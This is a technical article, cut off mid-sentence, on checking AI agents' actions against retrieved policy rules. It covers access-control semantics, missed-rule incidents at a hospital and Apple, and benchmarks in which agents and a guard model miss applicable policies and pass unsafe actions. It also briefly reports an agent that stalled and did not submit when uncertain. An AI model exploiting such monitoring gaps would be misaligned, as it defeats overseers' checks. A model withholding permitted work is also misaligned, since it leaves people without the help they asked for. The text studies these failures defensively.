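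OASIS illustrates NotApplicable with a medical company whose only rule permits any action by anyone with an email address at the company. Bart Simpson, whose address is at simpsons.com, asks to read his own medical record. The rule's condition is false for him, so the decision is NotApplicable. A Deny would be wrong, because the company has no rule against his request. (Whether he gets to see the record depends on what the enforcement point does with NotApplicable.)

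In this scheme, if the system tries to evaluate a rule whose effect is Deny and fails, it records that the result could have been a Deny, and the combining algorithm can take that into account. But if it never tries to evaluate Rule D, it doesn't record that a Deny was possible.

ACAL allows two ways of choosing which policies to evaluate. The system can load all of them and test each one's target, a scope condition for a whole group of rules. Or it can query a database for the applicable policies and then test the targets of those that come back. Testing the targets catches a policy that the query returned by mistake, but not one that the query left out.

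Even a checker with four possible decisions would therefore approve the jacket refund if a retriever supplied its rules. It would receive Rule P without Rule D and return Permit. If the retriever had also missed Rule P, the checker would return NotApplicable. It would not return Indeterminate, the only decision that signals a fault, in either case.

### How a missing fact turns into a Permit

A formal system can fail to apply a prohibition even when it evaluates every rule. ACAL's rules look up attributes, OASIS's term for facts about the request, and each lookup returns a collection of values. A setting called MustBePresent determines what happens when an attribute is missing. If the setting is true, the lookup returns Indeterminate, and the system can report which attribute it needs so that the enforcement point can supply it and resubmit the request. If the setting is false, which is the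 default, the lookup returns an empty collection.

Suppose the shop writes Rule D as "deny if any card that receives money differs from the card used for the purchase", and a request arrives without the receiving card. The evaluation goes like this:

1. The lookup of receiving cards returns an empty collection.
2. ACAL's test for "any" is false on an empty collection, since there is no card in it that could differ.
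3. Rule D's condition is therefore false, and the rule returns NotApplicable.
4. Rule P finds that the purchase was 20 days ago and returns Permit.
5. Deny-overrides finds no Deny among the results, so the decision is Permit.

Every step follows the specification, and none produces an error. The system makes the closed-world assumption at another point. It has no record of a different card, so it proceeds as if none exists.

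Writing the rule as a permission doesn't necessarily help. "Permit if all the receiving cards match the purchase card" gives the same result, because ACAL's test for "all" is true on an empty collection. "Permit if any receiving card matches" would return NotApplicable when the card is missing, which is better, but it would also permit a refund split between the customer's card and the partner's. A more direct fix is to set MustBePresent to true for the receiving card. Setting it for every attribute would turn ordinary requests into errors, because many attributes are optional. Most refunds, for example, have no gift-card number.

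OASIS warns about rules that depend on something not being true. One of its examples is a rule that permits access unless the person is a credit risk. If the system doesn't know about the credit risk, it may grant access that it should have refused. The information may be missing because the server that holds it is down, or because the person the rule is meant to stop has used privacy settings to hide it.

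In another example, everyone in an engineering department except secretaries may change the source code. The department then merges with one where secretaries are called "administrative assistants". Unless somebody updates the rule, the assistants can change the code. This is the same kind of mismatch as between "card" and "instrument", but in a system that uses exact conditions and no similarity search.

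### What false passes do to the totals

Suppose the shop's checker handles 10,000 refund requests, of which 200 violate exactly one rule each. Suppose also that the retriever finds the violated rule 70% of the time and the judge never makes a mistake. The checker rejects 140 of the violating requests and passes the other 60, along with all 9,800 legitimate ones.

Those 60 false passes have little effect on the usual statistics. The checker gave the right answer on 9,940 of 10,000 requests, so its accuracy is 99.4%. Of the 9,860 passes it issued, 60 (0.6%) were wrong. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of recall.

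| Recall | Violations caught | False passes | Accuracy | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 140 | 60 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 200 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

A checker that approved everything without reading any rules would be 98% accurate, because 98% of the requests are legitimate. If a share v of the requests are violations and recall is r, the share of passes that are wrong is v(1 − r) / (1 − vr). When v is small, this share is small whatever the recall, so a low rate of wrong passes is weak evidence that the search works well. The share of violations that got through, which is 30% here, does measure this, but the shop can't calculate it without knowing about the 60 violations that its checker didn't report.

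The people involved are unlikely to notice the false passes. All 140 rejections are correct, so a manager who reviews complaints about rejected refunds will find that the checker was right each time. The 60 customers who got refunds against the rules have no reason to complain. If an auditor picks 100 passes at random, there is a 54% chance that the sample contains no false passes.

A retriever with 70% recall might miss any given rule about three times in ten, roughly at random. Or it might always find the rules behind 140 of the 200 violations and never find the rules behind the other 60. In the second case, the same violations get through every time, and a customer who notices one can repeat it. Two well-documented failures, at a hospital and at Apple, were systematic in this way.

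### The alert that stopped for new patients

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, often disturbs the thyroid gland, so Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston wants patients who take it to have a thyroid test every year. Its records system showed the doctor an alert suggesting the test if a patient had been on amiodarone for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. When no alert appeared, the doctor could reasonably assume that no test was due.

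*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes an alert for patients taking amiodarone that failed after the system's internal code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099 in November 2009. Nobody updated the alert, so it still checked for code 40. It kept working for patients who were already taking the drug, because their records kept the old code, and failed only for those who started the drug after the change.

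This made the failure very hard to see. The alert only applied after a year of treatment, so the change had no effect for the first year. After that, the number of alerts fell slowly as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them.

The fault was found by chance in February 2013, more than three years after the code change, when Wright was demonstrating the system for a comparison of products from different vendors. Wright chose this alert as an example, but it did not appear for several test patients who had been on amiodarone for over a year and had never had the thyroid test. The hospital fixed the fault the next day.

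The researchers estimated the number of missing alerts by fitting a linear trend, adjusted for weekends, to the daily counts from before and after the fault. The trend predicted 33,293 alerts during the fault, but only 23,519 appeared, so about 9,774 were missing. The number of patients affected is probably smaller, since the same alert can appear several times for one patient. The alert still produced 71% of the expected volume, close to the 70% recall in the shop example, although it missed every patient with the new code.

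The team then reviewed the history of all 201 active alerts and found another that had stopped appearing. It suggested a blood lead test for two-year-olds, and Massachusetts law requires regular lead testing of children. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, apparently by accident, one on the patient's sex and one on smoking, without specifying which values should match. The system treated such conditions as false, much as ACAL's "any" test is false on an empty collection, so the alert could never appear. The fault suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts over 850 days. Someone later removed the two conditions, again without recording the change, and the alert resumed.

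At the same hospital, by contrast, users quickly reported failures that produced too many alerts. One alert suggested drugs such as aspirin, which keep blood platelets from clumping, for heart patients who weren't taking any. An outside service that classifies drugs malfunctioned and reported that no drug belonged to that class. The system then found no such drug in anyone's record, treated this as meaning that no heart patient was taking one, and showed the alert for all of them. This is also negation as failure with incomplete information. It produced 69,592 unnecessary alerts in 19 days, and users began reporting the problem almost immediately. They complained just as quickly when an upgrade led the system to suggest mammograms for a two-month-old boy.

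The researchers also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' computer systems. Of these, 27 had seen at least one malfunction in their alerts, and about two-thirds saw one at least once a year. Eighteen named changes to codes or data fields as a cause. When asked how they had found the faults, 24 mentioned user reports, but only nine mentioned ongoing testing and six reviews of performance reports. None was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very confident or not at all confident.

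The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, so the percentages don't describe hospitals in general. The survey also counted malfunctions of every kind, and it probably understates how often alerts fail to appear, because users tend to report wrong alerts and overlook missing ones. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found similar patterns across organisations and records systems, including malfunctions after updates to code sets.

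### The company name that didn't match

US companies may not do business with anyone on a sanctions list kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury. Each entry works like a rule that forbids dealings with one person or firm. Companies screen their customers and suppliers against the list and go ahead with business when they find no match.

On February 24, 2015, OFAC added a Slovenian software company, SIS d.o.o., and its majority owner, Savo Stjepanovic, to its sanctions list as significant foreign drug traffickers. SIS had been selling apps through Apple's App Store under an agreement from 2008. Apple screened the new names against its developer accounts the same day and found no match. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple later explained that its software had failed to match "SIS DOO", the name in Apple's records,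 with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The abbreviation "d.o.o." is the standard Slovenian term for a limited liability company.

Apple had other information that could have revealed the match. SIS had given Apple the same address that OFAC published. Apple also had Stjepanovic's full name, but as an "account administrator", and it screened only people listed as "developers". So the rule was on the list and the facts that made it apply were in Apple's files, but the screening compared only one field and did so badly.

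The consequences grew while the match went unnoticed. In April 2015, Apple let SIS transfer some of its apps to a company formed days after the sanctions. In September, SIS agreed to transfer the rest to another company, whose owner took over the SIS account and replaced its bank details with his own. Apple's staff did not review these changes, and Apple did no further screening.

Apple identified SIS as a possible match in February 2017, after improving its screening software. It immediately stopped payments on the SIS account but kept paying the company that had received the first batch of apps, and the apparent violations continued until May. In all, Apple made 47 payments connected with the blocked apps and collected $1,152,868 from customers who downloaded SIS apps over 54 months.

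Apple voluntarily reported the matter to OFAC and settled for $466,912. The legal maximum was about $74 million. OFAC considered the case non-egregious but found that the number of apparent violations, their duration and the "multiple points of failure" showed reckless disregard for the sanctions rules. Apple reconfigured the software to handle differences in spelling, capitalization and national company suffixes, and introduced a yearly review of the software's matching. It also began screening the people and banks that receive developers' payments, since better name matching would not have linked the transferred apps to SIS.

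## How often AI agents and guard models miss the rule

In 2026, several research groups measured how often AI systems find the rules that apply to a case. Their results range from 7% to more than 99%, largely because the search tasks differed. Some systems had to pick one broad policy out of ten, while others had to find more than a dozen documents among several hundred. Missing a rule doesn't always change the outcome, so the most useful tests are those that recorded both missed rules and outcomes.

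### A handbook with 1,290 documents

The largest library belongs to a test of healthcare administration from May 2026. Chen, Metelski and colleagues (2026), in *χ-Bench*, gave AI agents simulated patients, 20 simulated healthcare apps and a handbook of 1,290 documents on workflows, insurance rules and medical policy. An agent starts from a table of contents and opens the documents it thinks it needs. There are 25 tasks of each of these kinds:

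- Prior authorization: the agent works for a clinic and asks an insurer to approve a treatment in advance.
- Utilization management: the agent works for the insurer and decides whether such a request meets the insurer's policy.
- Care management: the agent calls a high-risk patient, asks for consent and writes a care plan.

Utilization management is the closest to policy checking, since the agent has to compare a request with written criteria.

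The researchers tested 30 combinations of model and agent software, using models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each combination attempted every task three times, for a total of 6,750 trials. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 28.0% of its trials. A healthcare worker who had not helped build the test tried 15 of the tasks and completed 13.

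For each trial, the researchers compared the policies the agent opened with those the answer key cites. On average, agents opened only 29.3% of the cited policies.

That figure probably understates how much the agents read. In prior authorization, measured recall is below 2%, but the answer key identifies decision-tree steps by codes that rarely appear in the record of what an agent read. Calculated from the published rates and trial counts, recall is about 22% for utilization management and 64% for care management, or 43% for the two together. Agents acting as the insurer's reviewer still apparently opened fewer than a quarter of the policies they needed, though this may also be an undercount because the key cites policies by section number.

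A list of the files an agent opened also doesn't show which rules it relied on. In *RuleTrek* (2026), a newer test, agents search a rule repository on their own and must cite the exact file and location of every rule they use.

Across all the combinations, agents acting as the insurer's reviewers succeeded in about 31% of trials where the correct decision was to approve, 17% where it was to deny, and 3% where it was to ask for more information. Agents that overlook reasons to deny would produce this pattern. But the figures come from only 25 tasks and don't show how many of the failures were wrongful approvals.

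### Did reading the policies help?

Combinations with higher recall tended to succeed more often. When Chen and colleagues ranked the 30 combinations by recall and by success, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Yet average recall was 27.6% in successful trials and 29.5% in failed ones, as if reading the policies made no difference.

The nearly equal averages come from mixing the three kinds of task:

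| Kind of task | Recall in successful trials | Recall in failed trials | Trials that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care management | 82.3% | 62.9% | 6.5% |
| Utilization management | 26.3% | 21.0% | 18.6% |
| Prior authorization | 2.5% | 1.5% | 13.2% |
| All | 27.6% | 29.5% | 12.8% |

Within each kind, the successful trials had higher recall. But care management had by far the highest recall and the fewest successes, so it made up 36% of the failed trials and only 17% of the successful ones, which raised the average recall of the failures. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to prior authorization, but by their own counts it made up about a third of both the successes and the failures, so it can't explain much of the reversal.

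The correlation of 0.77 avoids this problem because every combination attempted the same 75 tasks. But it doesn't show how much a given agent would improve if it read more policies, because a poor agent will open few policies and also fail for unrelated reasons. In one trial, Grok 4.3 described an entire insurance review in prose without using any tools. It opened no policies and failed, but giving it the policies would hardly have helped.

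The mix of tasks also undermines Chen and colleagues' inference that agents that misread a policy's criteria had typically not read the source closely. They base this on the recall of only 18.5% in trials that failed through such misreading, but most of those trials involved prior authorization and utilization management, where recall was low in failed trials generally. Applying each task type's average recall for failed trials to the misreading cases gives 18.0%, so agents that misread the criteria had opened about as many policies as other agents that failed on similar tasks.

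Rerunning GPT-5.5 with parts of the handbook removed gives better evidence that access to the rules matters. Without the sections on how each role does its work, success in utilization management fell from 32.0% to 17.3%, while removing the medical library barely changed it. In prior authorization, GPT-5.5 did slightly better with both parts missing than with only one. With one part left, it checked exhaustively and then did not submit when uncertainty remained.

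### Separating missed documents from bad reasoning

To tell missed documents from misunderstood ones, researchers can hand the same model the documents it needs and see how much it improves.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, March 2026) tests agents in a simulated bank. The bank's library has 698 documents, about 195,000 tokens, covering products, internal policies and tools. In each of 97 tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer and has to leave the bank's database in the correct state. A task needs 18.6 documents on average. In one task, the customer wants to freeze a lost card, but the policy for that card and its transaction history require the agent to cancel it.

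The agents could use two embedding searches, BM25 or ordinary command-line tools, and could search as often as they liked. The embedding searches and BM25 returned ten documents at a time. In a separate set-up, the researchers put exactly the needed documents in the prompt.

GPT-5.2 had the best score with search, 25.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the best score with the documents supplied, 39.7%. The gap between these scores reflects both the effect of searching and the difference between the two models. The table therefore compares each model's score using its best search method with the same model's score when the documents were supplied.

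| Model | Success with documents supplied | Success with search | Search as a share of supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 25.5% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 15.7% | 12.4% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.8% | 22.4% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 20.6% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33.3% | 15.7% | 47% |

Most of the failures remained when the models were given every document they needed. Opus still failed about 60% of the time, and having to search for the documents raised its failure rate by another 15 percentage points. Searching raised GPT-5.2's failure rate by only 7 points.

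Subtraction understates the harm from searching, though, because a missed document makes no visible difference in a task the model would have failed anyway. The last column is more informative. When the models had to search, GPT-5.2 lost about a fifth of the successes it could have had, and Gemini 3 Pro lost more than half. If models get better at applying the documents, missed documents could account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

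Missed documents don't explain the whole gap. An agent given the right documents also had no irrelevant text to read and no long series of searches to manage. When Shi and colleagues put the entire library in the prompt, the best score was only about 12%. The library is longer than the texts in which Eliav found that models could reliably find facts.

Recall, the share of needed documents that appeared at least once in what the agent read, was 57% for Opus and 28% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning off. Both models used the same embedding search and the same library, so the difference came from the queries they wrote. At 57% recall, an agent misses about eight of the 18.6 documents needed in an average task.

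Changing the number of documents per search, the embedding model or the ranking method did not significantly improve results, which makes sense if agents never search for the documents they need. The researchers attributed about 23% of failures to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. In one task, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the library also described referral bonuses for other accounts.

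Scores have since risen. In a post that discusses Claude Opus 4.7, Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, put the remaining room for improvement at about 63 points, which implies a best score of about 37%. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of models, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5% on a version it calls τ³-Banking. If the set-ups are comparable, the best score has doubled, but these models still fail about half the time. The totals don't show whether newer models find more of the documents or make better use of them.

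### A guard model that learned to choose

The guard model of Jiang and colleagues selects the right policy far more often. It reads short descriptions of the available policies and opens up to five. It is small for a current model, with four billion parameters. The researchers trained it on synthetic records of agents at work, each paired with the policy that applied. After training on worked examples, it selected the right policy about 94.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for selecting that policy and for reaching the correct verdict, raised this to 98.5%.

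The guard also opened more policies on average, up from 1.9 to 3.2. It earned the selection reward if the right policy was among those it opened, with no penalty for extra ones, so part of the improvement may come from opening more policies. It still chose well, because less than 1% of the time did it open decoy policies that the researchers had made up. It opened the right policy in about 99.4% of cases with a library of ten and 97.1% with a library of 50, compared with about 32% and 6% for picking 3.2 policies at random.

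These numbers are less reassuring for the shop's 400 rules than they look, because the guard selects whole policies rather than individual clauses. The default library has 30 policies with 358 clauses in total, or about 12 each. One policy covers external messaging in general, with clauses on authorization, secrets and confirming the recipient, and the guard receives all of them once it opens the policy. This is like opening the shop's "Payments" chapter, which would bring in Rule D (the ban on paying someone else's card) along with everything else in the chapter.

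Each record also has only one policy marked as correct. If two policies apply and the guard finds only the marked one, the result counts as a success even though the guard missed the other.

Finding the right policy didn't guarantee the right verdict either. On a validation set, reinforcement learning cut the share of wrong selections from 8.7% to 1.4%, but the share of cases where the guard judged unsafe behaviour safe fell only from 8.4% to 6.8%. Even if every remaining wrong selection had caused one of these misjudgements, wrong selections would explain only about a fifth of them. In the rest, the guard had the marked policy and still missed the violation. It may have misapplied that policy or needed another one.

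### When the wrong rule works almost as well

*When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein, June 2026) reports a case where missing the rule seemed to matter surprisingly little, unlike the cases so far, where it appeared harmful.

One study used records of customer-service agents at a simulated airline, each cut off just before the agent acted. A small language model trained for the task then classified the action as one to allow, check further or refuse. The model's input was a summary of the request, the facts so far and one statement from a pool of 122. Some statements were rules, such as not offering compensation unless the customer asks, and others were facts about a booking.

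The search ranked the rule that governed the decision first in only 6 of 85 cases (7%). Four different retrievers placed it in the top five only 18% to 24% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% at a simulated retailer with 51 statements. Choosing a section first and then a rule within it lowered the retailer's figure to 35%, because the chosen section often didn't contain the right rule.

The researchers then gave the model different statements and compared its decisions, which they scored by macro-F1. For each of the three possible decisions, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that decision with how often it gives that decision when it should. Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, and a perfect score is 1.

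| Statement the model received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The governing rule | 0.604 |
| The top search result | 0.580 |
| A random wrong statement | 0.315 |
| None | 0.206 |

The top search result was the wrong statement 93% of the time, yet the model did almost as well with it as with the governing rule. A second retriever gave a similar score, 0.571. The 7% hit rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how useful the search was to this model.

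The two inputs may still differ in quality. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.23 to +0.21, so the search result might lower the model's score by more than a third or raise it by about as much. The interval is wide because the 85 cases come from only 15 tasks, and cases from the same task tend to be similar. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 0.05, but their data can't rule out a loss more than four times as large. The gap also grew to about 0.15 when they trained the model too little or too hard.

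Of the 79 wrong statements, the researchers judged 59 inapplicable, 10 partly relevant and 10 sufficient for the right decision. All ten sufficient statements were in cases where the model should refuse, which fits the point that when an action breaks several prohibitions, any one of them is enough to fail it. Counting the four exact matches, the top result was sufficient in 14 of the 18 refusal cases. But the ten came from only two tasks, and the one person who labelled them knew the correct decision.

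It is less clear why the 59 inapplicable statements didn't hurt more. They resembled the request much more closely than random statements did, and many described facts about a booking, so the model may have used them as extra information about the case. They were also longer, which might have helped. A model that reaches the right decision from a booking fact hasn't checked the rule, and the same approach may not work on a new kind of violation.

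Macro-F1 also weights all three decisions equally, so two systems with the same score can let through quite different numbers of violations. Even with the governing rule, 0.60 is a low score for software that is supposed to control an agent.

### Why the rates differ so much

It is tempting to put the differences down to library size, since the highest rates come from the smallest libraries:

| Test | Library | What the system had to find | Rate |
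|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 10 to 50 broad policies | One policy, among up to five choices | 99.4% to 97.1% |
| Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein, retailer | 51 short statements | One rule, in the top five | 55% to 60% |
| Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein, airline | 122 short statements | One rule, in the top five | 18% to 24% |
| Shi and colleagues | 698 documents | 18.6 documents on average, over many searches | 28% and 57% for two models |
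| Chen and colleagues | 1,290 documents | All the policies in the answer key | 29.3% |

Size can't be the whole explanation, because the guard model and the retailer's search both worked with about 50 items, yet their rates were roughly 97% for the guard and 55% to 60% for the search. The guard had trained on thousands of similar examples, while the search used standard models without this training. The guard's policies also had descriptions of when each one applies, which the retailer's statements lacked. In the guard's training, the wrong choices were decoys or policies about unrelated operations. Selection is also harder when a shop has many similar rules, such as separate ones for gift cards, store credit, closed cards and partners' cards.

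Within the same test, the guard's selection errors did rise almost in proportion to library size, from about 0.6% to 2.9% as the library grew fivefold. At that pace, the error rate would be about 23% with a library of 400 policies. Two points are too few to establish a trend, and nobody has tested the guard on a library that large, but the small drop in its selection rate is no reason to expect good results with hundreds of policies.

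Finding everything also gets harder as the number of items needed grows. The guard needed to find only one policy to succeed, while an agent at the simulated bank needs an average of 18.6 documents. Even if the agent found each document with a probability of 97.1%, independently of the others, it would find them all only about 58% of the time.

If the shop groups its 400 rules into 30 well-described policies and trains a model to choose among them, the guard's results are the closest comparison. If it indexes each rule separately and uses a standard search, the airline and retailer results are closer. Neither test used real company policies, so the shop would have to measure its own recall.

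These tests include few requests that no rule covers. All 85 airline cases had a governing rule, and only two of the 97 tasks at the simulated bank check that the agent doesn't invent an answer when the documents lack one. Jiang and colleagues assume that the library always contains an applicable policy, and their training rewarded the guard for making a valid selection but never for concluding that nothing applied. If a customer asks the shop to change a delivery address and no rule covers addresses, a guard trained this way would probably open the nearest policy, find no violation of it, and report the request as safe.

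## What to decide when no rule matches

If a customer asks the shop to change a delivery address and none of the rules the judge receives applies, the checker has a no-match result. It can search again with a larger k or a reworded description before it applies its default, which may be to allow the change, deny it or refer it to staff.

A no-match result can mean that the library has no rule about addresses, and the shop then has to decide whether its agent may do things that no rule covers. It can also mean that the search missed an existing rule, in which case a wider search might help. The checker can't distinguish these cases from the result alone.

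### Where default deny comes from

Designers of access-control systems mostly choose to deny access when no rule matches. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, fail-safe defaults, is to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". Nobody has access by default, and the system grants it only under the conditions set by the rules. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965.

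They gave two reasons. First, the designers of a large system will not have thought carefully about every object, and it is safer if nobody can reach the ones they overlooked. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants access tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that excludes people tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The unnecessary and missing alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital followed the same pattern.

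*Understanding Cedar policies*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains how to control an AI agent's tools with Cedar, an open-source policy language. Its refund example contains a mistake of the harmless kind. The requirements say that only a user called John may process refunds, and only for $500 or less, but the sample policy permits refunds of *less than* $500. Cedar therefore denies a refund of exactly $500, and John would discover the mistake the first time he tried one. If the rule had instead been a prohibition with $5,000 typed for $500, the system would allow refunds that it should block, and John would have no reason to complain.

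The argument about mistakes works best for a library that contains only permissions. The University of Kent's *Decision Making in PERMIS* (2012) describes an access-control system of this type. Adding a rule to PERMIS can turn a refusal into a grant but never the reverse, so losing a rule can only make the system stricter. The shop's library also contains prohibitions, and losing one of those can turn a refusal into an approval whatever the default is.

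### From a decision to an action

ACAL, the access-control draft that distinguishes Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate, leaves the default to the enforcement point. OASIS defined three types in the older XACML 3.0 standard:

- A base enforcement point allows the request on Permit and blocks it on Deny. The standard leaves its behaviour on NotApplicable and Indeterminate undefined.
- A deny-biased enforcement point allows the request only on Permit.
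- A permit-biased enforcement point blocks the request only on Deny.

A decision can come with an obligation, such as notifying the fraud team. When the checker returns Deny with an obligation, a permit-biased enforcement point blocks the refund only if it recognises the obligation and can carry it out. Otherwise, the refund goes through.

OASIS recommends turning NotApplicable into Deny but notes that many web servers treat it as Permit. Treating it as Permit is risky when a request can take several forms. For example, a server may accept "/public/../private" as equivalent to "/private". A rule that blocks only "/private" doesn't match the longer form, so the server returns the private page. OASIS considers it safe to treat NotApplicable as Permit in a closed environment, where every application uses the exact syntax that the policies expect. A customer who writes "put it on Sam's Visa"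 isn't using any such syntax.

The draft's security chapter also states that an enforcement point must deny access unless it receives an explicit Permit, which contradicts the undefined behaviour of the base type. A designer should therefore choose a bias explicitly.

Another way to avoid NotApplicable is to choose a combining algorithm that never returns it. Deny-unless-permit returns Permit if any rule does, and Deny otherwise. Permit-unless-deny returns Deny if any rule does, and Permit otherwise. The table shows what both return for the jacket refund, with deny-overrides for comparison.

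| What happened to Rules P and D | Deny-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search found both | Deny | Permit | Deny |
| The search found both, but D caused an error | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit |
| The search found P and missed D | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| The search missed P and found D | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| The search missed both | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |

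Deny-unless-permit lets a single Permit outweigh any number of Denies, so it would approve the jacket refund even if the search found Rule D. The shop should therefore combine its rules with deny-overrides first, then apply deny-unless-permit only to the combined result. In OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Public review 04*, a 2012 mailing-list exchange, someone asked how to turn a NotApplicable for the whole set of policies into a Deny, and a reply suggested using deny-unless-permit at the root. But if the root holds separate policies from the refund and finance teams, one team's Permit will override the other's Deny.

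### Why PERMIS stopped denying everything else

PERMIS originally returned Deny whenever no rule granted a request. Its designers had assumed that the enforcement point would never consult any other system, so PERMIS had to refuse any request its rules didn't cover. This caused trouble once companies began to combine several policies. Suppose the shop checks an address change against both a refund policy and a shipping policy and combines the results with deny-overrides. If the refund policy returns Deny merely because it has no rule about addresses, that Deny overrides the shipping policy's Permit.

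In the 2012 design, PERMIS first checks whether the request is within the policy's declared scope, then whether a rule permits it. In the University of Kent's example, the policy covers printers and web pages, and lists the actions that make sense for each. A request to print a web page is out of scope, so PERMIS returns NotApplicable. A student's request to print 150 pages is in scope, but the rule permits only jobs under 100 pages, so PERMIS returns Deny.

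The shop could use the same distinction to interpret a no-match result. If it has declared that its library covers refunds, a refund request that matches no rule probably means the search failed. If a request about a delivery address matches no rule, it is more likely that nobody wrote one.

Some products keep the simpler approach. According to its documentation, one release of Cerbos, a commercial access-control system, has no "no opinion" result and treats the absence of an explicit allow as a deny. This works well as long as no other system contributes to the decision.

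### What the default changes for the jacket

Suppose a second customer also wants a refund on a partner's card, but the original card is closed and a supervisor has approved the payment. Rule X lifts Rule D here, so the checker should approve this refund but still reject the one for the jacket. The table shows the outcome for every combination of rules the search might find, assuming the judge applies them correctly and a prohibition outweighs a permission.

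| Rules found | Jacket, default allow | Jacket, default deny | Closed card, default allow | Closed card, default deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, D and X | Rejected | Rejected | Approved | Approved |
| P and D | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected (wrong) | Rejected (wrong) |
| P and X | Approved (wrong) | Approved (wrong) | Approved | Approved |
| P | Approved (wrong) | Approved (wrong) | Approved | Approved |
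| D and X | Rejected | Rejected | Approved | Rejected (wrong) |
| D | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected (wrong) | Rejected (wrong) |
| X | Approved (wrong) | Rejected | Approved | Rejected (wrong) |
| None | Approved (wrong) | Rejected | Approved | Rejected (wrong) |

If the default is to refer, a person decides the cases where the two defaults would give different outcomes, and the other results stay the same. Finding the exception X without P doesn't count as a permission, because X only lifts a prohibition. AWS makes the same point about exceptions in Cedar.

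Default deny prevents the false pass on the jacket only if the search misses both Rule P and Rule D. If the search finds P, the checker has a permission and doesn't apply the default. The actual search found P and missed D, so the shop would have lost the money under any default.

In the earlier example of 10,000 refund requests with 200 violations, suppose one permission covers each request and the search finds each rule 90% of the time, independently of the others. With default allow, the checker passes 20 violations and wrongly rejects no requests. With default deny, it passes 18 violations, two fewer, but wrongly rejects 980 legitimate requests because the search missed the permission they relied on.

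The result is very different if the search tends to miss a permission and a prohibition together, perhaps because the description is too vague to match either. If it always missed both or neither, default deny would stop all 20 false passes but still wrongly reject 980 requests. A shop can't know how much default deny protects it until it knows which rules its search misses together.

A better policy engine would not solve the problem either. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar denies by default and that a prohibition always overrides a permission. But those guarantees cover only the policies the engine receives, so they don't help if the retriever leaves out Rule D.

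The default may also never be used. A top-k search returns k rules for practically any request, so it will return five for a change of address even if none concerns addresses. Software that applies its default only when the list is empty will therefore almost never apply it. A judge that only looks for violations will pass the address change, as the guard model of Jiang and colleagues probably would. The shop then has default allow in practice, even if its settings specify default deny. To avoid this, the judge has to report which retrieved rules apply, and the checker has to treat "none of them" as a no-match result.

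### Similarity thresholds and required permissions

A designer can make empty results possible by having the search drop any rule that scores below a similarity threshold. The search for the address change might then return nothing, and the default would apply. But a threshold helps little in the jacket case. Suppose Rule P scores 0.82, the gift-card rules about 0.70 and Rule D 0.64. A threshold of 0.75 keeps P and drops the others, so the checker still has a permission and no prohibition. The threshold would drop D even if D ranked in the top five.

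A low threshold can help if it replaces the top-k limit. If the search returns every rule that scores above 0.60, it finds Rule D in this example even at rank 20. The right threshold is hard to choose because scores vary with the length and wording of the request. With the same threshold, the search may find Rule D for one customer but miss it for another, or return half the library.

Requiring a permission for each part of the action prevents more false passes. A refund has a date, an amount and a destination, and the payment tool needs all three. Suppose the shop requires one permission for the timing and another for the destination. It rewrites Rules D and X as a permission to pay the card used for the purchase, or another card if the original is closed and a supervisor approves. For the jacket, the search finds Rule P, which covers the timing, but no rule permits payment to the partner's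 card. The checker therefore denies the refund whether or not the search finds the rewritten rule.

This works because missing a rule now makes the checker stricter, as it does in PERMIS. However, it also wrongly rejects more requests. If the search finds each permission 90% of the time, independently, it finds both only 81% of the time, so default deny wrongly rejects 1,862 of the 9,800 legitimate requests instead of 980. Someone also has to list the parts of every action that need permission. If the list for refunds leaves out the destination, the jacket refund passes again. Some prohibitions are also hard to rewrite as permissions. For example, a ban on dealing with anybody on a sanctions list would have to become a permission to deal with everyone else, and checking that permission still requires the sanctions list.

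### What each mistake costs

Whether to allow or deny depends on how likely a violation is and how much each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the request violates a rule. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_violation, where C_violation is the cost of letting a violation through. Denying it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_block, where C_block is the cost of blocking a legitimate request. Denying is cheaper when

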